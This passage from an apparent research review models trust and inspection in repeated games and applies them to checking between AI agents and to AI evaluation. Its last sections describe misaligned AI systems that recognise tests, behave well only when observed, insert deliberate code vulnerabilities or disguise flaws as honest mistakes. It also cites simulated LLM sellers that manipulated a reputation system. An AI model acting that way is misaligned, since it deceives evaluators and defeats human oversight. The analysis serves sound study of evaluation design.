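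In the ten-round game, Dirkmaat found no significant change in checking from round to round, even though trustors might be expected to check less as a good record grows, or near the end, when they have little use for the result. Experience seems to have made some difference. Subjects who started as trustees checked more when they became trustors than those who started as trustors, perhaps because they had faced the temptation themselves. Trustful trustors checked less than other trustors did, but only among subjects who had first played without checks. Each subject played each version only once per role, so we can't tell how much people would check after long practice.

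The single-round choices predicted behaviour in the ten-round game fairly well. Honest trustees honoured trust about as often in late rounds as in early ones, while the others honoured it less and less. But in the open-ended game, the same classification did not predict which trustees would honour trust, even without checks.

Dirkmaat also considered whether checks might offend honest trustees. Honest and selfish trustees differed less in ten-round games with checks, which would fit this idea. But honest trustees behaved no differently after a round in which the trustor had checked them.

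### When the trustee's quality can change

All these games assume that a trustee's type is fixed, so evidence about it never goes out of date. Achim and Knoepfle (2025) drop this assumption in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*. In their model, a trustee's quality is either good or bad and can change over time. For example, a supplier that follows safety rules this year may stop next year.

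The trustor gains *H* per month while she trusts a trustee of good quality, loses *L* per month while she trusts one of bad quality, and gets nothing while she doesn't trust him. She can learn his quality only by paying *k* for an inspection. The trustee benefits from her trust whatever his quality, but effort lowers his payoff. All trustees have the same preferences, so none is trustworthy by nature.

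Quality changes through random shocks, which arrive at an average rate of λ per month. After a shock, quality is good with a probability equal to the trustee's effort, η, and bad otherwise. Effort ranges from 0 to 1. If *p* is the trustor's belief that quality is currently good, then between inspections it changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = λ(η − *p*).

In a short period d*t*, a shock arrives with probability λd*t*. If it does, the probability changes from *p* to η. Her belief therefore moves towards η, the level of effort she expects from him, and moves faster when shocks are more frequent. An inspection sets the belief to 1 if he passes and to 0 if he fails.

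Suppose there is one shock every ten months on average, so that λ = 0.1. After a passed inspection, the belief develops as follows:

| Months since he passed | No effort | Half effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 87% | 100% |
| 6 | 55% | 77% | 100% |
| 12 | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 24 | 9% | 55% | 100% |

The trustor should trust him if *p* is above *L*/(*H* + *L*), the same threshold as in a single round. If *H* and *L* are equal, the threshold is 1/2. So when she expects no effort from him, a perfect result justifies her trust for only about seven months.

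In this model, a trustee who has passed twenty inspections has no better reputation than one who has just passed his first, because the trustor learns from the latest pass that his quality is good now, and earlier results add nothing. This is partly because she is assumed to know already how often shocks arrive and how much effort he will make. If she had to estimate these from experience, a longer record would be useful.

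### Blind trust, inspection and blind distrust

The trustee makes an effort only if it improves his chance of passing a future inspection by enough to be worthwhile. A distant inspection gives him little incentive, because he discounts the future and because another shock may undo his work before then. With λ = 0.1 and a discount rate of 1% a month, an inspection twelve months away gives him only about 27% as much incentive as one that is about to happen.

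The trustor doesn't want to inspect when she is already fairly sure of his quality, whether good or bad, because the result would probably not change what she does. Inspections are most valuable to her near the threshold for trust. As a result, Achim and Knoepfle find three regions of belief. Their richest type of equilibrium, in which trust can recover after a failure, looks like this:

| Trustor's belief | Does she trust him? | Does she inspect? | His effort |
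|---|---|---|---|
| High (blind trust) | Yes | No | None |
| Intermediate, after falling from a high level | Yes | At random, at a constant rate | Partial, and rising as the belief falls |
| Intermediate, after rising from a low level | Only if he passes | At once | Full until the inspection |
| Low (blind distrust) | No | No | Full |

For example, if *H* and *L* are both 10 a month, an inspection costs 4, and the shock and discount rates are the same as before, the model's inspection region runs from about 40% to about 78%.

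After the trustee passes an inspection, the trustor's belief is 100%. For about the next two and a half months, she trusts him without inspecting, he makes no effort, and her belief falls to 78%. Then she starts to inspect at random while still trusting him. He makes some effort, which reaches about a third of the maximum when her belief is 70%. Her belief falls more and more slowly toward 62% but never reaches it, because at that level his effort would be just enough to keep it steady.

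If he passes a random inspection, the cycle starts again. If he fails, her belief drops to zero and she stops trusting him. He then makes full effort for about five months, until her belief has risen to 40% and she makes a scheduled inspection. He has a 40% chance of passing it and regaining her trust. If he fails again, she distrusts him for another five months.

Achim and Knoepfle point to similar patterns in practice. The US workplace safety regulator leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site. Foreign donors froze aid to Pakistan and Kenya because corruption was rising, and eventually resumed payments after the governments made reforms. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since regulators and donors may have had other reasons for what they did.

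### Why some inspections are random and others scheduled

While the trustor trusts the trustee, he wants to make an effort only if she will inspect soon, but she wants to inspect only if he has made little effort. If he knew when she would inspect, he would prepare, and she would then have no reason to inspect. So she has to inspect at unpredictable times, and he has to make a partial effort.

After a failed inspection, the trustor's and trustee's interests agree. He wants her to inspect once he has improved, and she is willing to inspect once he has worked for long enough, so a fixed date for the next inspection suits them both. But they may fail to coordinate. If he expects no further inspection, he makes no effort, and if she expects no effort, she never inspects again. The relationship then ends with the first failure, even though both would prefer it to recover.

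The rate of random inspections must keep the trustee indifferent about his effort. Let *r* be his discount rate, *c* the monthly cost of full effort, and *G* the difference between his prospects after passing and after failing. The rate is then

(*r* + λ)(*c*/λ) / (*G* − *c*/λ).

As with the 22% rate in the trust game, the trustor must inspect more often when good behaviour costs the trustee more, and less often when he has more to lose. If *c* is 1 and *G* is 35, the rate is 0.11 × 10/(35 − 10) = 0.044 a month, or one inspection every 23 months on average. The rate stays the same throughout the random phase, regardless of how high her belief is or how many inspections he has passed. Each pass earns him another break from inspections, but the breaks don't get longer.

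### Why cheaper inspections can hurt

A lower price for checking could only help the trustor in the trust game with a fixed checking rate, but in Achim and Knoepfle's model it can remove the trustee's reason to make an effort.

Part of the trustee's reward for passing an inspection is the break that follows, when he enjoys the trustor's trust without making any effort. When inspections become cheaper, she starts inspecting again sooner. In the example, lowering the cost from 4 to 1 shortens the break from about two and a half months to just over one. The shorter break makes the relationship less valuable to him, so he has less reason to work for a pass.

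For most trustees this need not matter. But if a trustee gains barely enough from the trustor's trust to make effort worthwhile, even a small fall in the cost of inspections can leave only equilibria in which he makes no effort. Achim and Knoepfle prove this for the type of equilibrium that ends after the first failure. Very expensive inspections do not help, because above a certain cost the trustor never inspects and the trustee never works.

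The result depends on the trustor being unable to commit to forgoing cheap inspections. She would sometimes do better if she could promise the trustee a longer break from inspection, but once her belief has fallen far enough, she prefers to inspect.

Communication can help after a failure. Suppose the trustee can tell the trustor when his quality has improved, and she then inspects immediately. He will sometimes claim an improvement that hasn't happened, but his messages still shorten the wait and prevent some useless inspections. Messages don't help while she trusts him, because he would always say whatever kept her from inspecting.

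The trustor also does at least as well when trust can recover as when the first failure ends the relationship for good, even though permanent distrust is the harsher threat. When recovery is possible, she begins to inspect at a higher level of belief, so the trustee makes more effort.

### A trustor who can commit to inspections

The breaks and cycles arise because the trustor cannot commit to inspecting. Achim and Knoepfle note that if she could, the best long-run policy would be much simpler. Either she would inspect at a fixed rate and always trust the trustee, who would always make full effort, or there would be no inspections, trust or effort.

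Under the policy with inspections, the trustee's quality stays good and the trustor knows it. Each inspection confirms what she already believes, so she would skip it without a binding commitment. The checks that deter an opportunist in the trust game have the same problem. Players might solve it without a formal commitment if the trustee could see whether she inspects and stopped making an effort when she didn't. Achim and Knoepfle rule this out by assuming that behaviour depends only on her current belief about his quality.

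Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator who can commit and who wants a firm to make full effort at all times. The firm benefits from a reputation for quality, so inspections motivate effort because their results affect that reputation. They also tell the regulator the firm's quality, which the regulator values knowing. They find that periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections at a constant rate are best when it mainly needs to motivate effort.

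A regulator who mainly wants information learns little from a second inspection soon after the first. Uncertainty about the firm's quality grows between inspections, so spacing them evenly makes sense. Random inspections would sometimes come too close together and sometimes too far apart.

With periodic reviews, however, a firm has the least reason to make an effort just after it has passed one. To keep it working even then, the reviews must be frequent. With the earlier numbers, a pass is worth 35 to the firm and must be worth at least 10 in present terms at every moment. The reviews can then be at most 11.4 months apart, because

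35 × e^(−0.11 × 11.4) ≈ 10.

Random inspections give the same incentive every day, and an average of one every 23 months is enough. The regulator therefore needs only about half as many inspections.

A regulator may care about both incentives and information. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Varas and colleagues describe a policy in which the regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms, which it leaves alone, and another of all other firms, which it inspects at random. This resembles the break and the random phase in Achim and Knoepfle's model, but here the firm makes full effort during the break too, because it knows the regulator will keep to the policy.

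Inspections can also become less frequent over time under commitment. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), an employer commits to both an employment plan and a way of monitoring the worker. Under the best plan for sustained effort, the worker's job becomes more secure over time. Bad news about his work leads to immediate dismissal, but the monitoring produces bad news less often and with greater precision. This is consistent with the calculation for the trust game, since a worker with a more secure job has more to lose. The employer can monitor less because of what she has promised him, even if his past work has taught her nothing about his type.

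### Reputations that trustees build and then spend

An earlier model by Qingmin Liu (2011) also produces cycles of trust, but its trustee has a fixed type that trustors don't know. As Achim and Knoepfle describe it, the trustee meets a series of trustors who each deal with him once and decide whether to acquire costly information. He repeatedly builds a good reputation and then "milks" it by exploiting the trust it brings him.

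When information is costly, some trustors will not look for it, so an opportunist can profit from a reputation and later rebuild it. The model by Liu and Skrzypacz has similar cycles, but it assumes that trustors see only the last few rounds. In Liu's earlier model, trustors' own choices about what to find out limit what they know.

Liu's trustors are identical and each plays only one round, so they all acquire information with the same probabilities. None of them inspects the trustee, passes him and then stops checking for a while. Achim and Knoepfle's trustor does, because she stays in the relationship and remembers when she last inspected. Their trustee also uses his reputation differently. Liu's opportunist exploits trustors who don't know his type, but Achim and Knoepfle's trustor knows that the trustee makes no effort after he passes an inspection. She trusts him anyway because his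 quality will probably stay good for some time.

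## Rules that stop checking after good behaviour

A buyer who has dealt with one supplier for years probably checked the first few deliveries carefully, found nothing wrong and now inspects only occasionally, without calculating how often she should. Several recent papers, most of them written with AI systems in mind, examine how well such simple rules work.

In these papers, a player trusts her partner when she checks him less than she could, which is a narrower sense of "trust" than in the trust game. This definition is practical because an observer can count checks without knowing what the player thinks.

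### A threshold for good behaviour

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A player who checks what the other did loses 0.25. The game lasts fifty rounds on average.

In tit-for-tat, the classic strategy for this game, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The player has to check the partner's move in every round, and each check lowers the player's payoff.

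Han and colleagues' alternative starts in the same way. The player also keeps a count of her partner's cooperative moves minus his defections. Once the count reaches a threshold of 3, she checks his move with a probability of 25% each round and otherwise cooperates without looking. If a check reveals a defection, she goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

The exploiting counterpart cooperates until he reaches the same threshold and then always defects. Han and colleagues assume he knows her exact threshold, which is the worst case for her.

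Their payoff formulas treat the game as lasting exactly fifty rounds. With a cooperative partner, a tit-for-tat player loses 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 to checks and keeps 37.5. The threshold player checks in the first three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining 47, for a total of 14.75 checks. She loses about 3.7 to these checks and keeps 46.3, which is 8.8 more than the tit-for-tat player.

With an exploiter, tit-for-tat limits the damage to one round. The threshold player needs four rounds on average to discover the defection, so she loses 3 more. She saves 1 on checks in those four rounds, because the formula charges her nothing until she has caught him. The rule therefore costs her 2 overall. If a share *x* of her partners are exploiters and the rest cooperate, she does better than a tit-for-tat player when

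8.8(1 − *x*) > 2*x*,

which holds as long as fewer than about 82% of them are exploiters.

The result depends heavily on how often she checks after the threshold, so the next table repeats the calculation for lower checking rates. The last two columns compare what an exploiter earns from a threshold player with what he would have earned by following the threshold rule himself.

| Chance of a check after the threshold | Her saving with a cooperative partner | Her extra loss with an exploiter | Exploiter's payoff | His payoff from following the rule |
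|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.8 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 46.3 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 6.4 | 22.1 | 48.1 |
| 4% | 11.3 | 15.0 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| 3% | 11.4 | 18.0 | 53.0 | 48.9 |

A player who lowers her checking rate to 25% gets most of the possible saving. Below that, she saves little more, while her losses to exploiters grow quickly. At about 3.5%, exploitation begins to yield a higher payoff than cooperation.

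A longer probation would not solve this. Suppose she raises the threshold from 3 to 20 and checks 3% of the time after it. The exploiter's advantage over an honest player grows from about 4 to about 10, because he has fewer rounds left to lose when she catches him. If the chance of another round stayed constant, as in an open-ended relationship, the longer probation would not change his temptation. In both cases the remaining checks deter him, as in the inspection models, and she uses the clean record only to decide when to start saving money by checking less.

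### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues do not ask what a rational player would choose. They simulate a population of 100 players, each of whom follows one of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, the threshold strategy or its exploiter. From time to time, one player compares her average payoff per round with another's and may copy the other's strategy. She does so with probability

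1/(1 + e^(−0.1*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other player earns. In a cooperative population, a threshold player averages 0.93 per round and a tit-for-tat player 0.75. The tit-for-tat player would then copy the threshold player with a probability of 50.4%, while the threshold player would copy her with a probability of 49.6%. Such a small difference adds up over many comparisons, but chance also matters, and a worse strategy sometimes takes over. Players occasionally switch to a random strategy, so none disappears for ever. The researchers then calculate how much of the time the whole population follows each strategy.

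Nobody in this model has beliefs about types or applies Bayes' rule. The threshold player reacts to her partner's record, but three cooperative rounds affect her the same way however much they reveal about the partner's type. Her partners don't look ahead either. Cooperation spreads through selection, rather than through foresight as in the control effect, because players who defect lose later payoffs and others copy them less often.

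If everyone stopped checking, an opportunist who understood the game would defect at once. In an evolving population, however, players would keep cooperating until someone happened to try defection and others copied it. Continued cooperation soon after a cut in checking would therefore be poor evidence that the cut was safe.

The threshold strategy is the most common of the five when a check costs up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also does well when checks cost nothing, and the population mostly defects when they cost a lot. Adding the threshold strategy and its exploiter generally increases cooperation, even when a check costs almost as much as cooperating.

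There is an exception when checking reduces a player's payoff only slightly and threshold players rarely check. Exploiters then become more common, and the population cooperates less than it would if tit-for-tat were the only conditional strategy. The threshold strategy therefore does best with an intermediate rate of checking.

Han and colleagues vary the stakes by multiplying all the game's payoffs while keeping the cost of a check the same. In games of about twenty rounds, threshold players do best at medium stakes. When the stakes are tiny, checking isn't worth its cost, and when they are very high, exploiters dominate because the remaining rounds are too few to make up for one successful betrayal. In longer games, the threshold strategy remains the most common even at high stakes.

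### Other dilemmas and mistakes

The prisoner's dilemma is a harsh test, because a player always does better in a single round by defecting. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to two milder games. In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but may doubt that the other will. In a snowdrift game, each player would like to leave the work to the other but would rather do it herself than see it left undone.

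The threshold strategy, in which players check carefully at first and then only occasionally, is common in all three games, but it raises cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect is high. It makes little difference in stag hunts. Players who reciprocate help cooperation get started in those games, and then players who always cooperate take over, because checking would lower their payoff and they face little risk without it.

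Players in the paper's model also sometimes defect by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players handle this badly, because the other player retaliates and the first then retaliates in turn. A threshold player who isn't checking misses the mistake, so both go on cooperating.

As mistakes become more frequent, the threshold strategy becomes less common relative to constant defection, but it is still common at an error rate of 5%. It still increases cooperation at error rates of up to 10%, and in the prisoner's dilemma the increase is largest when players make mistakes in 2% to 3% of rounds. When players make mistakes, the strategy also increases cooperation in stag hunts. The payoff comparison above therefore leaves out an advantage of infrequent checks, which is that they keep the player from punishing mistakes.

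When Perret and colleagues lowered the post-threshold checking rate from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the two milder games and fell in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the table above, where an exploiter checked at a rate of 4% gets almost as high a payoff as an honest player.

In the model, it is hard to exploit the same player twice, because a player who discovers a defection never returns to occasional checking. Perret and colleagues point out that forgiveness could help honest partners after a mistake, but could also let exploiters rebuild a good record and then defect again. The threshold and the rate of checking are fixed, so players cannot become more careful as the number of exploiters grows.

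There is some evidence that people use such rules. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment by Goeschl and Jarke in which participants in a repeated trust game had to pay to see what their partner had done. They checked less when checks cost money, and less in later rounds. Dirkmaat's subjects, whose checks were free, showed no significant decline over ten rounds. Two experiments with different designs aren't conclusive, but the contrast suggests that people check less partly to save money, and not only because they have become more confident.

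### Users and AI developers

In these games both players have the same choices. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and developers who decide whether to make it safe. Each user deals with a developer for ten rounds. An adopted system earns its developer 4 per round, and safety costs the developer 0.5. A developer whose system is unsafe pays a penalty that represents regulation.

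A user gains 4 per round from a safe system and, in the main example, loses 0.8 per round from an unsafe one. She follows one of five strategies:

- She always adopts.
- She never adopts.
- She plays tit-for-tat, adopting at first and then continuing only if the last round was safe.
- She plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three safe rounds in a row, then keeps adopting and checks 25% of the time.
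- She plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks 25% of the time.

The table shows average payoffs per round when a check costs 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1.

| User's strategy | User, safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
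| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Fewer checks after safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Fewer checks after unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If every user always adopts, a developer earns more with an unsafe system (3.9 against 3.5). Users who check can change this even when they are few. If a share *x* of users always adopt and all the others use one of the three checking strategies, safety pays when

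3.5 > 3.9*x* + 0.39(1 − *x*),

or when *x* is below about 89%. So 11% of users can discipline developers on behalf of everyone else. The difficulty is that those 11% pay for checks while the others enjoy the same safe product for nothing. When developers are safe, users who always adopt therefore earn the most, and others copy them until too few people check.

When Bashir and colleagues simulated very large populations with these payoffs, the outcome depended on the cost of a check. When the cost was low, developers became safe and stayed safe. At a cost of 0.5, the populations cycled: users stopped checking, developers built unsafe systems, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking. Developers then turned to unsafe systems, and users stopped adopting them.

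The analysis finds three simple outcomes that can be stable:

- Nobody adopts and developers make unsafe systems. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.
- Everybody adopts unsafe systems. This is stable if such systems are still better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody adopts safe systems. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

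If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty is high, the first and last outcomes are both stable, so the result depends on where the populations start. Bashir and colleagues conclude that strategies with thresholds don't change which outcomes are possible, but affect which one the populations reach and how fast.

In the last outcome, the penalty alone deters developers from offering unsafe systems, because in the model they are penalised each time someone adopts one, whether or not the user checks. In reality, a regulator would first have to find out about the unsafe system.

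The model also omits the exploiter from the earlier papers. Every developer is either always safe or always unsafe, so a user who checks less after three safe rounds is never wrong. If we add a developer who is safe for three rounds and unsafe from then on, he earns a total of about 24 from a user who checks 25% of the time after those rounds, compared with 35 if he stays safe. He gains from switching only if she checks less than about 4% of the time. The omission therefore makes little difference at the paper's rate of 25%, but the model cannot be used to study what would happen if users became more careless.

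### Trial and error instead of imitation

Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Each of their 100 simulated users and 100 simulated developers keeps an estimate of what each strategy earns. After every game, an agent moves its estimate for the strategy it used towards the payoff it got, by 5% of the difference between the two in the main version. The agent normally picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but 1% of the time it picks one at random.

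This kind of learning differs from the learning effect. The agents learn which strategy works well, as the lenders did in the model by Chong and colleagues, but they don't form beliefs about their particular partner.

Safe development survived higher checking costs under trial and error than under imitation. At a cost of 1, many users always adopted, but enough others kept using the threshold strategy to deter unsafe development. At a cost of 2, the threshold strategy and tit-for-tat died out, developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting.

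Random choices explain much of this resilience. When Bashir and colleagues raised the share of random choices from 1% to 10%, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2, although most users always adopted. With five strategies, 10% random choices mean that about 6% of users pick one of the three checking strategies at random, which is more than half of the 11% needed in the calculation above. In the finite-population version of the imitation model, by contrast, random changes are so rare that all users normally follow the same strategy, so no checkers remain when that strategy doesn't involve checking.

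Faster learning had the opposite effect. When agents moved their estimates by 20% of the difference, users stopped checking sooner, and safe development had collapsed completely at a cost of 1.5. Users who quickly stop checking after a run of good results may undermine the conditions that produced those results.

### Checks between AI agents

Language models may not follow any of these rules. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their checks on teammates as the teammates' track record grew. The models played an escape game in which four agents need a four-part password. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, an agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

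In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle itself, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

The model under test played A, B and C. D was a script whose answers Chen controlled. The other agents could infer that D was wrong only from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that had submitted a wrong password.

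Models differ in how cautious they are to begin with, so Chen compared each one with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The next table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column gives the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle, both without memory and after D had been wrong in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game | Share of checks on D |
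|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% → 22% |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4 mini's smaller drop was statistically significant.

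After D's single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while the two Claude models still spread theirs across the team. Opus made more checks in total than when D had never failed, but Sonnet made the same number. When D instead failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus went from 1.33 to 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87.

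Opus and Sonnet aimed a larger share of their checks at D when its two failures were close together than when they were far apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D, and Sonnet 57%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were 37% and 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. The timing hardly changed the total number of checks.

Chen sees this as a departure from simple Bayesian counting, in which only the number of failures matters. Chen suggests that the models remember a short story about D, and that two failures in a row make that story more convincing. Alternatively, the models may have missed some isolated errors, since nobody announced them.

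The experiment penalises indecision heavily, so its scores are weak evidence of how much checking is best elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the lowest, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. The ranking also depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched the best score when D was always right but fell well behind Sonnet when D failed twice in a row. The samples were small, with five runs per model for a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures.

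### What the agents had learned

Most of the large drop in checks came from fewer checks on the other agents, which were copies of the same model, so the drop is not all due to D's good record. Multiplying the total number of checks by the share aimed at D gives a rough estimate of how often each model checked D. For Opus, this fell from about 1.2 to about 0.2 per game, which accounts for less than a third of its total reduction. For GPT-5.1, it fell from about 0.2 to 0.06, a small part of its total reduction.

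Some of what the agents learned was therefore probably about the team or the game. Chen quotes an Opus agent that explained its behaviour by citing a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games. The lending experiments are ambiguous in a similar way.

### Whether the teammates could respond to checks

D could not behave strategically because its script fixed which games it would get wrong. It made the same errors however often the others checked it, which Chen lists as a limitation. The other three agents could make real choices, and each might have relied on another to pay for the checks. But none of them gained from a wrong answer, so the checks had no betrayal to deter.

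The experiment therefore measures learning about D and the team, but not control. This matters most for the result that looks most efficient. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 checked it about once in seventeen games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed none of its checks at D. More checks would have been wasted on a script with a perfect record, but an opportunist who noticed the lack of checks could have started to cheat.

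*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven newer models on 324 scenarios and calculated the best decision in each. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios. The other six models often paid for tests they didn't need. In one case, all six bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. In one group of scenarios, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved any later decision.

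The partners in these scenarios follow rules that the researchers specify in advance, so a test that cannot change the trustor's decision wastes money. If a partner anticipates checks, the same test might be worth buying because it deters him from cheating, even if the trustor already knows what it will show. A model that scores perfectly on such a benchmark could therefore check too little when its partner can gain from cheating.

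Language models can be partners of this kind. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that simulated sellers, in a market where buyers relied on reputation alone, exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being instructed to. The researchers detected an intention to manipulate most often in the early rounds, at a rate of 43%, before buyers had enough feedback to monitor the sellers.

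An experimenter could measure control between AI agents by replacing Chen's script with a model that gains from wrong answers, and varying whether that model can see how often its teammates check.

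## AI systems that may know they are being observed

A system that can tell when someone is checking it could behave well only during the checks. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode while they lasted, so the test results revealed little about how much the cars polluted on the road. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of advanced AI systems could fail in the same way.

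AI developers test a system before releasing it for real use. In the trust game, the tester is the trustor, the system is the trustee and the test results are its record. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues objectives that its developers don't want. A misaligned system that behaves well only when this serves its objectives is an opportunist. If it recognises a test, it can pool with a trustworthy system by behaving the same way.

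The argument does not require a system to have desires or understanding, because training or selection can produce behaviour that looks strategic. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to keep digital organisms from reproducing quickly by checking them in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

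### The evaluation game

In the simplest version of their game, the trustor tests one copy of the system and sees whether it honours or abuses her trust. She then decides whether to deploy a second copy. If she doesn't, both sides get 0. If she does, she gets 1 when the second copy honours her trust and −1 when it abuses it. An opportunistic system gets 1 for abusing her trust in deployment and, in this example, 0 for honouring it.

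If the copies of an opportunistic system can tell the test from real use, the tested copy behaves well and the deployed copy abuses trust, so the test is useless. If they can't, both abuse trust with the same probability *p*. The system passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then gains 1 if it abuses trust in deployment, so its expected gain is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. At that value, the test has a learning effect, because it catches half of all opportunists, and a control effect, because those that pass still behave well half the time.

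Kovařík and colleagues extend the game to a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then, if deployed, 10,000 real tasks. In each test or task, the assistant writes either secure code or code with a deliberate vulnerability. The trustor initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is an opportunist, and she deploys it only if she finds no vulnerability in any test. The table shows how useful a clean record would be to her under five assumptions. The recognition rates in the last two rows are invented.

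| Assumption about an opportunist | Chance that it passes every test | Her belief that it is an opportunist, after a clean record | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It abuses trust 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| It always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| It can never tell | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| It recognises 1% of real tasks, but no tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |
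| It recognises all but one test in 2,000, but no real tasks | 61% | 38% | 10,000 |

A trustor who makes the first assumption treats misbehaviour as a fixed habit, as the mistaken observer did in the fifteen-round game, and would be almost certain that the assistant is safe. But if the assistant can recognise every test, she should still give it a 50% chance of being safe.

In the third row, the opportunist chooses *p* to maximise (1 − *p*)^1000 × *p*, which gives *p* = 1/1,001. If the number of tests rose from 1,000 to 10,000, these systems would abuse trust about a tenth as often, and 37% would still pass. Once deployed, each would leave about one vulnerability instead of ten. The additional tests therefore improve control but hardly affect learning.

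That balance is sensitive to small changes in payoffs, which can turn the same tests from a means of control into a means of learning. If the opportunist gained 0.01 from each real task in which it behaved well and 1 from each abuse, it would never abuse trust. It would pass every test and be safe to use, although the trustor would have learned nothing about its type. If it instead lost 0.01 from each real task in which it behaved well, it would abuse trust about 1.1% of the time, and fewer than one in 50,000 such systems would pass.

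Clues can remove both effects. In the fourth row, the opportunist behaves well until it sees something that occurs only in real use. Waiting is worthwhile even if it recognises only one real task in a thousand, and additional tests cannot expose it. In the fifth row, it recognises nearly all tests, so when it sees no clue, it infers that the task is probably real and abuses trust at once. More tests help here because each is another chance for it to mistake a test for a real task. With 2,000 tests, only 37% of such opportunists would pass.

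The table also assumes that the trustor notices every vulnerability. If an opportunist can write flaws that look like honest mistakes, it can do so without risk in every test and real task, so the tests limit only the harm that the trustor can recognise.

### A system that cannot remember its tests

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies AI systems that cannot remember earlier tests or tell whether the current task is real, which game theorists call imperfect recall. This assumption would be odd for a person, but it is plausible for an AI system because developers can reset it or run many copies that share no memories.

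Suppose that the trustor gains 1 from deploying a system that behaves well and loses 1 from deploying one that behaves badly. An opportunist gains 4 by behaving badly in deployment and loses 1 by behaving well. Both sides get 0 if she doesn't deploy the system. Deployment therefore benefits an opportunist only if it behaves well less than 80% of the time, and benefits the trustor only if the system behaves well more than half the time. She again starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the system is an opportunist.

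She could insist on a perfect record. With *N* tests, an opportunist then behaves well on each with probability 0.8*N*/(*N* + 1). It passes a single test 40% of the time, all of five tests 13% of the time, and all of twenty only 0.4% of the time. After many tests, almost all the systems she deploys are trustworthy, and she expects about 0.5. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect, which this report calls learning.

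She can do better with a more lenient rule. Suppose she runs very many tests and deploys any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly below 80%. An opportunist then behaves well just often enough to pass, and it does the same in deployment because it can't tell deployment from testing. She gains 1 from each trustworthy system and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from each opportunist, or 0.8 per system on average. Her tests still reveal the opportunists, since a trustworthy system never behaves badly. She deploys them anyway, because the rule makes them behave well often enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues call this the disciplining effect.

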